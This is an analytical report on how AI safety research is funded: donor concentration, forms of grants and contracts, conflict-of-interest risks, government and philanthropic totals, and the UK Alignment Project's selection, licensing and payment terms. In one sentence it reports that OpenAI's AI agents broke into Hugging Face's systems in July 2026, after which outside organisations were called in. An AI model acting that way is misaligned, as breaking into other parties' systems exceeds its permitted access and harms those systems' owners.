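# Government, academic and company funding for AI safety research, and its risks to reputation and independence

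## Kinds of funding and the risks that come with them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because AI systems act in ways nobody intended. Much of it is technical work to make AI models pursue the goals their developers meant them to have (alignment), to contain the damage if a model does not (control), and to measure what a model can do before its release. Other researchers work on laws, standards and institutions.

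University groups, nonprofits, start-ups and teams inside the frontier AI companies (the few firms that develop the most capable models) all do AI safety research. Redwood Research, for example, is a nonprofit that works on AI control. Theorem, a start-up that began as a nonprofit, builds tools for proving that AI-written code is correct. Outside evaluators test a company's models or review its safety claims. One of them, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

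Outside the companies, the field has relied largely on donations. Much of the money has come from a married couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. By the rough figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, Coefficient Giving paid out more than six times as much for AI safety in 2025 as the next funder. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving describes its own share of the field's philanthropy as concentrated and invites other donors to "correct our blind spots".

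When a field has one big donor, a research group whose work the donor likes may get most of its income from that source, "often 80%" according to an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*. A group whose work the donor doesn't like must compete for the rest, which the same essay guesses is about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. Another essay, *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, likens this to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. It also notes that AI safety has several other funders, though much smaller ones, so the comparison is too strong for this field.

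Many groups have responded by getting income from more sources. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). All three are philanthropic, though, and the number of philanthropists is limited. The alternative is non-philanthropic funding, which means money or resources from governments, universities, companies or investors.

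### Six forms of support

Universities classify incoming money because its type determines which rules apply. The University of Illinois' guide *Gift vs. Grant* and Utah State University's guide *Distinguishing Between Gifts, Grants, & Contracts* make much the same main distinctions.

A gift is a voluntary transfer from which the donor expects no economic benefit. The donor may name a broad purpose, such as a professorship or research in some area, but cannot take the money back or demand results. A grant is money for a stated purpose under an agreement that sets conditions such as reports, eligible costs and milestones. The researcher usually proposes the project, and often has to spend first and claim the cost from the funder afterwards. A contract is payment for a defined service or product that the payer receives, and the payer helps decide what the work will be. METR, for example, has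 a small contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office.

The University of Illinois System notes in its policy that some companies call their unrestricted gifts "grants", so it classifies funding by the terms of the agreement rather than the label. Utah State University lists signs that a supposed gift is something else: a clause about publication or intellectual property, a second agreement to sign alongside the award, or a project that uses the funder's proprietary data. The last sign matters a good deal in AI safety, because researchers often want access to a company's unreleased model as much as its money.

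In-kind support is anything useful other than cash, such as cloud computing, access to models, or free tokens (the units of text in which companies measure use of their models). METR takes no money from AI companies but uses a significant quantity of free tokens from them. In-kind support can come with as many conditions as a contract. When four outside organisations began assessing OpenAI's systems on its premises in November 2026, the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covered the scope of the work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

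An equity investor buys part of a company and makes money if the shares rise, so equity can fund only research that somebody might eventually pay for. A pooled fund combines contributions from several bodies and awards grants through one process. Pooling weakens the connection between any one contributor and any one recipient, but it also makes it harder to see who is paying, which some recipients do not want. Coefficient Giving usually advises donors individually for this reason. A conservative policy group, for instance, benefits from having funders its audience can identify as conservative.

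The table's rows on gifts, grants and contracts come mainly from the two university guides. The other rows describe common practice. A particular agreement can differ from any entry in the table.

| Form | Who sets the task | Who owns the results | Who may publish | When the money arrives | If the funder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | The recipient, within any broad purpose the donor names | The recipient | The recipient, freely | Usually at the start | The recipient keeps what it has |
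| Grant | The researcher proposes; the award fixes the scope | Usually the recipient | Usually the recipient, freely | Often in arrears | The funder may revoke the award and recover unused money |
| Contract | The funder, alone or with the recipient | Negotiable; often the funder | The recipient, sometimes only after the funder's review or approval | As costs arise or on delivery | The funder may stop the work |
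| In-kind support | The recipient, within the provider's terms | Usually the recipient | The recipient, subject to any access agreement | No money; credits or access instead | Access ends, and work that relies on it may stop |
| Equity investment | The company's managers, under pressure from investors | The company | The company, which may prefer secrecy | At each investment round | The company keeps the money but may struggle to raise more |
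| Pooled fund | The fund sets priorities; applicants propose projects | Usually the recipient | Usually the recipient | As the fund's agreement provides | Other contributors may fill the gap |

### Borderline cases

The table sorts funding by the form of the agreement. Anyone worried about conflicts of interest (situations in which a secondary interest, such as income, could bias a professional judgement) will also want to know whose wealth funds the payment, and whether that wealth depends on how well an AI company does. Sometimes the agreement looks like charity or public money even though the wealth behind it does not.

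The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the largest example. It can make gifts and grants like any other foundation, but most of its wealth, some $130 billion on paper, is a 26% stake in the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone*, the announcement of this arrangement, that the better OpenAI does as a company, the more the foundation will be able to give. In March 2026 he said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation would support independent testing of AI models and basic safety research, under a programme led by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. An evaluator with such a grant could be testing OpenAI's products with money whose value depends on how well those products do. One critic in The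 Chronicle of Philanthropy asked whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", referring to OpenAI's chief executive. It is too early to tell, as the foundation made no AI safety grants in 2025, by the count in the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

Donations from AI company employees are harder to classify. An Anthropic engineer who gives away shares is making a private gift and may well disagree with the company about safety. But *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own, and that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. The essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good) predicts that these donors will lean the same way without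 planning to, because they share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in Anthropic's success. It also gives the counterargument that the company employs thousands of people with diverse views, and that people who work for drug companies often donate to critics of the drug industry. Both views are guesses until most of the money has been given. METR already refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies.

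Some government funds include company money. The Alignment Project is an international fund for alignment research run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its backers include public agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several charities and venture investors, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a report in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, lists the support on offer as grants, computing resources from Amazon and Anthropic, and venture capital. It also lists Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, as a member of the fund's advisory board. A recipient can truthfully say that a government runs the fund, but not that the fund is free of company money. How much this matters depends on who chooses the projects and whether contributors can influence the choice.

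### Four risks

People who object to a source of money often have quite different harms in mind, and it helps to keep them apart.

Biased findings are the most familiar risk. A funder's interests can affect which questions researchers ask, which tests they run and which results they report, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said, when it announced this, that pooled or government funding would be better. The arrangement is an example of the risk, but it is not evidence that any finding is wrong.

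Mission drift is a gradual move from an organisation's own aims to work that funders will pay for. It can happen even if every report the organisation publishes is accurate. For example, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers might apply for a government grant in cybersecurity because no other government call is open. If it wins and hires security engineers, it could have nobody left who works on deception three years later.

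Reputational risk is the chance that a funder's identity or conduct makes others trust the recipient, or the field, less, even when the work is sound. Trust can fall even without a payment. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators such as METR should work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR was not meaningfully independent, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges praised METR's candour in the same passage and objected to these ties, not to METR's measurements.

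The last risk is that funding stops suddenly. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the Future Fund, a charitable fund that had paid for AI safety projects. Some recipients then faced clawbacks, which are demands to return money already paid.

Reducing one of these risks can make another worse. An evaluator that turns down company money protects its findings and reputation, but may depend more on a single donor who could stop giving. A start-up that sells its services no longer depends on donors, but it has to build what customers want.

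Donations carry risks too. The Future Fund was philanthropy, and so is the money that draws researchers towards the projects Good Ventures likes and away from those it does not. Donations can also raise problems of trust. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Semafor that the name "effective altruism" "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", as quoted in The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Part of that baggage comes from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and one of the movement's leading backers, who went to prison for fraud.

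Philanthropists can have conflicts of interest too. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz and Tuna fund, supports Redwood Research. Redwood was one of two organisations that OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, called in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, as Pollard reports, and Moskovitz has said publicly that Anthropic may be advancing too fast. None of this is reason to think that Redwood slanted its findings, but a critic who applied to Redwood the standard that Gyges applied to METR would have some grounds for criticism.

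New donations may tie safety philanthropy more closely to AI companies. The Next Web observes that much of the next wave of this philanthropy will come from shares in the companies under scrutiny, so a fall in the value of those shares would also cut the budget for scrutiny. A fair comparison of funding sources therefore has to weigh the risks of each, since none is free of risk.

Different kinds of evidence are useful for studying different aspects of these risks. Grant records and programme documents show who paid, how much and on what terms, but not whether the money changed a conclusion. Surveys of applicants are better at detecting mission drift, because researchers know when they have rewritten a project to suit a call but are much worse at noticing their own bias. A case report proves that a harm is possible and often shows how it happens. It does not show how common the harm is, and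 the press seldom covers grants that go well. Statistical studies can compare hundreds of papers with and without a sponsor. If the sponsored papers are more favourable to the sponsor's product, the reason may be bias, or sponsors may pick products likely to do well. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the payment arrangement at random, though usually for an artificial task or in a trade other than AI. Formal models work out what would follow if funders and researchers behaved in a certain way, without establishing whether they do. An organisation's policy on accepting money is evidence of what its leaders feared, but only weak evidence that the policy works. Much of the best statistical and experimental work comes from medicine and environmental auditing, where an auditor can measure a known pollutant against a legal limit. Evaluators of AI models do not yet have agreed standards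 of that kind, which could leave more room for a funder's influence and would certainly make it harder to detect.

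## How much money comes from governments, companies and donors

Donors still pay for most AI safety research outside AI companies and government institutes, and their lead grew in 2025. A 2026 dataset shows government money overtaking philanthropy around 2023, but only because it counts announced government budgets, some of them for governments' own staff, and leaves out most of what the largest donor gave.

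### Counts up to 2024

There are no official statistics for the field, so any total has to be added up from grant databases and press releases, and depends on what counts as AI safety. In an overview last updated in January 2025, the total for 2024 was $111 million. This included research on severe risks from advanced AI but not work on privacy, fairness or jobs. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $64 million, and other donors gave about $25 million. The only government money in the total was $10 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's basic research. Companies gave $13 million, most of it in one round of grants from OpenAI.

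Donors therefore supplied about four-fifths of the total. They also supplied some of the government money. The NSF's safety programme was worth $20 million over two years, of which Open Philanthropy provided $5 million.

The $111 million excluded the British government's AI safety institute and the safety teams inside AI companies. The overview estimated spending on the company teams separately by multiplying the number of safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a British start-up, by an average salary, then doubling the result to cover other costs such as offices and computing. This gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. A rougher projection for 2024 totalled $189 million, including $30 million for companies and $20 million for Britain.

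Spending on university research is even harder to estimate, because many professors work on relevant topics, such as making models robust, without calling it AI safety. One estimate discounted this work heavily for being only loosely related, but still put its value at about the same as the effective altruism movement's whole contribution. If that is even roughly right, counts of AI safety grants miss a large amount of public money from ordinary science budgets.

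### Governments in the 2026 dataset

The 2026 dataset lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, publications and the founding of organisations, and gives a source for each. Of these, 79 are itemised grants, meaning they have a specific amount, recipient and year. These grants total about $764 million: $415 million from donors, $339 million from governments, and $9 million from the AI Safety Fund, which frontier AI companies support through their industry body.

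Some of these "grants" are programme budgets. The table divides the public money by the purpose each government intended. The split of the British total is calculated from the dataset's figures and exchange rates.

| Public money in the dataset | Amount | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, founding budget | $125 million | The institute |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | About $34 million | Outside researchers |
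| ARIA, a British research funding agency | $74 million | Outside researchers |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $36.5 million | The institute, over five years |
| NSF | $20 million | Outside researchers |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | $19.7 million | The institute, over four years |
| DARPA, the US military's research agency | $10 million | Outside researchers |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million | No breakdown |
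| European AI Office | $9.8 million | No breakdown |

On this division, governments set aside about $138 million for outside researchers, or 41% of the public total, and $181 million for institutes. Outside researchers may have received more than $138 million, because institutes pass some of their budgets on as grants and contracts. They may also have received less, because a programme may not spend all the money it announces. Institutes' own scientists also do AI safety research, so their salaries count as government spending on the subject, but a nonprofit that wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving cannot apply for that money.

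Treating budgets as grants also distorts the dataset's breakdown of funding by research topic. The dataset assigns about $97 million to evaluating AI models, which makes evaluation look like one of the best-funded parts of the field, but two-thirds of that is the money for the Canadian, Australian and European bodies.

### Did governments overtake donors?

The dataset's itemised grants from the start of 2022 to mid-2026 total about $577 million, including $339 million from governments and roughly $230 million from donors. There was almost no government money before 2023.

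For 2023 alone, though, whether governments or the largest donors gave more depends on how one British commitment is counted. In April of that year the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. If all of it is counted in 2023, governments gave about $135 million, including the NSF's first $10 million. The two largest donors, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave between $76 million and $88 million, depending on how much of the latter's giving counts as AI safety. But a new taskforce could hardly have spent £100 million in eight months, and the institute's budget has since been about £50 million a year. If the money is spread over two years, the public total for 2023 drops to about $73 million, slightly less than those two donors gave. Of the public money, only the NSF's $10 million was clearly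 for outside researchers.

The dataset is even weaker on donors. It itemises $177 million of grants from Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy's annual totals up to 2024 add up to about $305 million. The $305 million includes $30 million given to OpenAI in 2017, which few people would now call a safety grant. The dataset has no 2025 total for Coefficient Giving, but the mid-2026 digest of funders gives a total of $400 million across 226 grants, which is more than the dataset's figure for all governments in all years.

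The figures for Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding, $64 million in 2024 and $400 million in 2025, probably cover different things. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, up more than 50%, which implies growth of around $350 million. If both AI safety figures were comparable, AI safety would account for nearly all of that growth. The digest added up the public grants of two whole funds, one of which deals with global catastrophic risks in general, while the earlier overview tried to pick out AI safety research. However, the digest could not include grants that Coefficient Giving keeps private. Even if the true figure for 2025 is half as large, Coefficient Giving alone gave more that year than the $138 million that governments have set aside for outside researchers since 2023.

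The next table shows how much the answer depends on the counting method. It leaves out company funding, and its last two rows add the digest's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving to the dataset's totals.

| What is counted | Donors | Governments | Governments' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itemised grants, 2005 to mid-2026 | $415 million | $339 million | 45% |
| Itemised grants, 2022 to mid-2026 | About $230 million | $339 million | 60% |
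| All years, with Open Philanthropy's annual totals to 2024 | $543 million | $339 million | 38% |
| The same, plus Coefficient Giving's 2025 total | $943 million | $339 million | 26% |
| The same, with only public money for outside researchers | $943 million | $138 million | 13% |

The claim that governments overtook donors holds only if announced budgets are counted as grants and most of Coefficient Giving's money is left out. But governments did become a significant source of money for the first time in 2023, as the dataset shows.

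The public total could also be too low. It includes the British institute's founding budget but not its later running costs, which would add a good deal. The dataset lists programmes in Singapore, Germany and India without amounts. It mentions the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance as one of several new national centres but gives no figure for it, and the digest lists no Chinese funder, so the percentages above describe funding outside China. Since the Chinese state pays for much of the country's science, a worldwide count would probably have a higher government share, but nobody has published enough to say how much higher.

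### Donors in 2026

The digest's estimate that Coefficient Giving will spend about $1 billion on AI safety in 2026 looks too high. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) put the organisation on track to give away $2 billion across all causes. Coefficient Giving's announcement of a $276 million joint grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo said that it had raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell, a charity evaluator focused on global health, from $175 million to $1 billion. If both figures are right, the remaining $1 billion has to cover farm animal welfare, scientific research and everything else as well as AI safety, so the digest's estimate could be right only if total giving ends up well above $2 billion.

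Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Smith, which is more than the NSF's whole two-year programme. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a later, much larger grant to Resolution, a nonprofit formerly called Sequent. Resolution was awarded $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. It plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical and experimental work on alignment. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

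That award is about as large as all the funding the dataset records from the British institute, and larger than the $111 million that the earlier overview found for the entire field in 2024. It also concentrates the field's money further. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution will pass a small part of the grant on to others and hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results.

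The donors in the digest gave roughly $550 million in 2025, more than 70% of it from Coefficient Giving. The forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion. Some of this money is counted twice, because funders give to one another, and several forecasts are crude. For example, the $350 million forecast for Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, comes from doubling the increase in its running total over the first half of the year.

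### Companies and investors

Companies barely appear in the grant counts, though they employ many of the people who do AI safety research. The dataset's only corporate funder is the AI Safety Fund, with $9.2 million, so it leaves out the roughly $10 million that OpenAI gave in 2024. Companies spend much more on their own safety teams. The estimate of $32 million a year for those teams predates the industry's growth in 2025 and 2026. The counts also exclude the free tokens and model access that evaluators such as METR use.

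The dataset lists investment separately from grants, with about $268 million in five rounds: $108.5 million for Protect AI, $50 million each for HiddenLayer and Goodfire, $40 million for Gray Swan and $20 million for Lakera. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Most of the others sell security products, and it is debatable whether their money counts as funding for AI safety research. The total depends even more on which companies are included. Anthropic has well-known safety teams, but it had raised over $7 billion by January 2025, far more than any other figure in this section.

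### Wealth that depends on AI companies

The sums that donors might give in future are far larger than anything in these counts.

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and its rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, or about 0.025% of its assets. Grantmaking has since sped up, and IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on The New York Times, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the past eight months and has paid several hundred million dollars.

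Much of this money has nothing to do with AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 community nonprofits that share another $50 million. The foundation plans to invest $25 billion in "AI resilience" and life sciences over the coming years (OpenAI Foundation, *Resilience in the age of AI*). The resilience programme has four parts: keeping AI models under human control, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The digest's guess is that the foundation will spend $250 million on AI safety in 2026, based partly on $130 million of grants announced by the middle of the year. Those grants cover all four parts, so the amount for research on AI models is probably much smaller.

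Anthropic's listing in November 2026 created a second pool of money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of donations. The company put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged roughly $23 billion in shares, which would bring in about $53 billion more from the company at a price of $95 a share. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offer price, though they can change their minds.

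The total without the founders was about $156 billion at $95 a share on 19 November, the first day of trading, and $144 billion four days later. At the offer price of $83, it would have been $136 billion.

It is unclear how much of this money will reach safety researchers. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for its grants. Of the gifts that Canelakes lists as already under way, $200 million is for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million is for placing early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million is for charities around San Francisco. Another $40 million went to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. None of these gifts is for technical safety research. Employees may choose differently, and Pollard reports that charities working on global health and animal welfare are already courting them.

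Berger told Smith that new AI fortunes could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if donors spend a tenth of their assets annually. One percent of that would match what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025, by the digest's count.

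## How the UK Alignment Project selects and pays its grantees

The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund for outside research on AI alignment and control, awarded about £27 million (roughly $36 million) to 60 projects in its first round. The institute (AISI) has published the fund's rules, cost guidance and standard grant agreement online, so anyone can see how the grant process works, from the call for proposals to the final report, and what obligations a researcher accepts with a grant.

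AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The standard agreement covers only grants that DSIT pays for, and the fund's other backers may set different terms.

### From the call to the final report

AISI opened the call on 30 July 2025 and closed it six weeks later. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI's handbook for the round, describes two stages.

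The first stage began with an eligibility statement, in which the applicant confirmed that the organisation was a university, nonprofit or company, that they had authority to apply on its behalf, and that they would supply whatever AISI needed for due diligence. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), these checks covered legal registration and financial health, and signs of financial instability or fraud would end an application. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the organisation for the length of the grant, so most PhD students could join a team but not lead one. Researchers without an employer could also apply, and AISI would usually find an organisation to receive the money for them.

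Applicants then submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and their proposed solution, 500 on deliverables and a timetable, and 200 to justify a rough budget. They also listed their five most relevant pieces of earlier work.

AISI judged these proposals against five criteria, and a proposal had to pass all of them: whether the project was relevant to the fund's aims, feasible, innovative and "actionable", and whether the team and budget were likely to deliver it. "Actionable" meant the work should have tangible outputs, and AISI asked applicants to consider how their research fitted the needs of industry or regulators. That could push a theorist towards more applied work, a mild form of mission drift. But AISI also told applicants it had no preference between theory and experiment, and several of the projects it funded are highly theoretical.

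In the second stage, AISI assigned each shortlisted proposal a research sponsor, an expert who commented on its scope, methods, risks and budget over three or four weeks while the applicant wrote the full application. A separate panel then assessed the application, and a selection board made the decision. AISI kept sponsors off the final panel "to avoid advocacy bias", since they might favour proposals they had helped to write.

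This arrangement limits the sponsors' power less than it seems to. Research sponsors also reviewed the expressions of interest, so they strongly influenced which proposals reached the independent panel. An applicant whose approach they thought misguided would probably have been eliminated at that first stage.

AISI planned to announce decisions between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks after the deadline. This is fast for a government but slower than Coefficient Giving's six weeks for Resolution. AISI's web page *How to apply* gave winners one week to sign the agreement, while the handbook gave them two. They were then supposed to start within another two weeks. DSIT's terms were not negotiable. After applicants pointed out that two weeks is too short to recruit a researcher, AISI said they could include hiring time in their plans and, if necessary, start as late as March 2026.

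During the project, recipients report on agreed milestones and typically have a monthly call with their sponsor. At the end they submit a final report, which AISI checks against the outcomes they promised.

### The odds of winning

In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The percentages below assume exactly 800 applications, so the true success rates at the first stage and overall were slightly lower.

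| Stage | Proposals that passed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | 101 of 800 | 12.6%, or about 1 in 8 |
| Full application | 60 of 101 | 59%, or about 3 in 5 |
| Whole process | 60 of 800 | 7.5%, or about 1 in 13 |

The fund accepted only 7.5% of proposals, but most unsuccessful applicants had done little work before they were rejected. Seven in eight proposals failed after applicants had written about 1,200 words, and more than half of those who went on to write a full application were funded. However, the fund gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so most people who applied did not learn why they were rejected.

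The awards went to projects in eight countries, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Without knowing how many applications came from each country, we cannot tell whether researchers in the other 34 countries had worse odds. Some people won more than once. At Stanford, for example, Ben Van Roy leads a project on a mathematical model of misalignment and works on a second about the data needed to capture people's honest preferences, according to the university's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

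The fund attracted people from outside the usual AI safety organisations. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a method of training models whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make the results of training easier to predict. A public call for proposals can draw researchers towards certain topics, just as a philanthropist's preferences can, and this one drew them towards alignment.

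### What recipients may spend, own and publish

The fund pays all of a project's eligible costs. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lists these as staff, materials and minor equipment, software, data, computing and travel, plus a share of indirect costs such as rent and administration. For indirect costs, a recipient can claim nothing, claim 20% of labour costs without further paperwork, or calculate the actual amount for AISI to check. Under the 20% option, a £450,000 grant spent entirely on labour and indirect costs would provide £375,000 for labour and £75,000 for indirect costs.

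Grants don't cover some ordinary expenses, including training, setting up a new organisation, and contingency funds. The ban on contingency funds could hurt recipients abroad, who budget in pounds at the exchange rate on the day they apply. If the pound then falls against their own currency, they may have to make up the difference themselves.

Recipients cannot spend the grant on lobbying, whether through an outside firm or their own staff, but they can still lobby with other money. They can use the grant to give evidence to parliamentary committees, answer relevant public consultations, and offer independent advice to government where that fits the purpose of the grant. For example, a researcher could tell a committee of MPs that a safety rule is too weak, but could not use the grant to campaign for a stronger one. The lobbying ban would matter little to a mathematics department, but a policy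 group would have to keep careful timesheets to show that the grant did not pay for lobbying.

Recipients own what they produce, but DSIT receives a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use it in support of other projects, and can pass that right to others. DSIT defines "use" to include reproducing and selling the material. In principle, it could give an AI company the right to use a monitoring tool that a grantee had built. That might make investors less keen on a start-up that hoped to sell the tool, though a nonprofit that planned to give it away would lose nothing.

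The rules on publication are less clear. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, AISI answered that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of its money, and that projects backed by venture capital might involve commercially sensitive information. It advised applicants to check before releasing results. DSIT's standard agreement does not generally require approval for research papers. It allows research grants to cover publication costs, and mainly requires recipients to acknowledge the funding, display the department's logo and protect its confidential information. There is therefore little sign that DSIT can suppress unwelcome results from research it funds. Researchers funded by another backer would need to read that backer's agreement.

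DSIT has more power over the project. It can change the scope or size of the grant on "reasonable written notice", but the recipient may not change the work at all. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice (about six weeks), and DSIT accepts no liability for the cost of laying off staff. An organisation that hires a researcher on a one-year contract is therefore committed for much longer than the government is.

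The agreement also restricts where else a recipient gets its money. AISI told applicants that they could have other funders for the same project if they declared them, but the agreement lets DSIT refuse permission to accept that money. A recipient is also in default if it takes money, for any purpose, from somebody whose activities are, in DSIT's reasonable opinion, likely to bring the project or the department into disrepute. DSIT can then suspend payments or demand its money back, though it must first give the recipient a chance to fix any problem it thinks fixable. If such a clause had applied in 2022, a group that accepted money from FTX's Future Fund shortly before FTX collapsed might have had to repay its government grant as well. An organisation that seeks public money to become less dependent on one donor could therefore give the government a say in its choice of other donors.

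### Companies and the £315,000 threshold

British law limits public subsidies to businesses because subsidies can give one firm an unfair advantage. AISI therefore warned that an enterprise might be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in certain small public subsidies over the past three fiscal years.

An organisation is an enterprise if it sells goods or services in a market, so the threshold can matter to charities too. AISI advised that universities and nonprofits would generally be exempt, and gave the example of a university doing fundamental research without commercial sales. A nonprofit that sells evaluations to AI companies is a less clear case and would benefit from legal advice before applying. The average award in the first round was about £450,000, which is above the threshold. DSIT also makes its grants on the basis that the funded work is not commercial.

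AISI also offered to introduce companies to some of the fund's backers, who would consider for-profit applicants and might offer venture capital instead of a grant. Apart from the introduction by a government institute, this is ordinary start-up investment, and it requires no monthly claims.

### What payment in arrears costs

DSIT pays the grant monthly in arrears. A recipient must first do the work and pay for it, then send DSIT a claim by the tenth working day of the following month. DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim, but the agreement sets no deadline for approval.

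Suppose a nonprofit wins £450,000, the average award, for a 12-month project that costs £37,500 a month. Assume it sends each claim two weeks after the month ends, DSIT takes two weeks to approve it, and the money arrives 30 days later. The delay is about two months, so the nonprofit recovers January's costs at the end of March. The table shows its position at the end of each month, just before that day's payment arrives.

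| End of month | Spent so far | Received so far | Advanced by the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £37,500 | £0 | £37,500 |
| 2 | £75,000 | £0 | £75,000 |
| 3 | £112,500 | £0 | £112,500 |
| 4 | £150,000 | £37,500 | £112,500 |
| 12 | £450,000 | £337,500 | £112,500 |
| 13 | £450,000 | £375,000 | £75,000 |
| 14 | £450,000 | £412,500 | £37,500 |

The nonprofit must find £112,500, a quarter of the grant, and keep covering nearly that much in costs before it is paid, until the project ends. The last payment arrives two months after the work ends.

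These figures depend on how fast DSIT approves claims. The nonprofit would need £75,000 if DSIT approved and paid each claim within two weeks, and £150,000 if approval took six weeks. The length of the project matters even more. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and a £450,000 project lasting six months would require an advance of £225,000, half its budget.

A university can usually cover such sums from its general funds, and many already do on other public grants. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, normally pays quarterly in arrears, according to its *Supplementary HE Guarantee Cost Eligibility Guidance* (2025). With the same two-month delay, quarterly payment would raise the advance in this example to £187,500.

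The gap between spending money and being paid could deter a small nonprofit from applying. Contingency costs are ineligible, loan interest is not listed as eligible, and the recipient needs DSIT's written consent to borrow in connection with the grant. An applicant with almost no reserves might fail the financial checks anyway. Many of the organisations that most need early payment will therefore have to ask a philanthropist to cover the gap, so they will still need private funding after winning the public grant.

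AISI may make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances. If DSIT treats an advance of £112,500 as payment for the first three months' costs, the recipient then starts to claim in arrears and has the same £112,500 gap by the end of month six. The advance prevents this gap only if DSIT lets the recipient hold it as a float until the project ends. DSIT can ask for the return of unspent and uncommitted money at the end of its financial year on 31 March, so a recipient would want written permission to keep the float.

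### Who pays and who chooses

AISI launched the fund with £15 million and had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. AISI gave no separate figures for Microsoft, Amazon Web Services or Anthropic when it announced the awards, so the companies' combined share is above a fifth, but the exact figure is unclear.

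Without the extra money, the £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects at the average award size, instead of 60. OpenAI's contribution alone was enough for about 12 projects.

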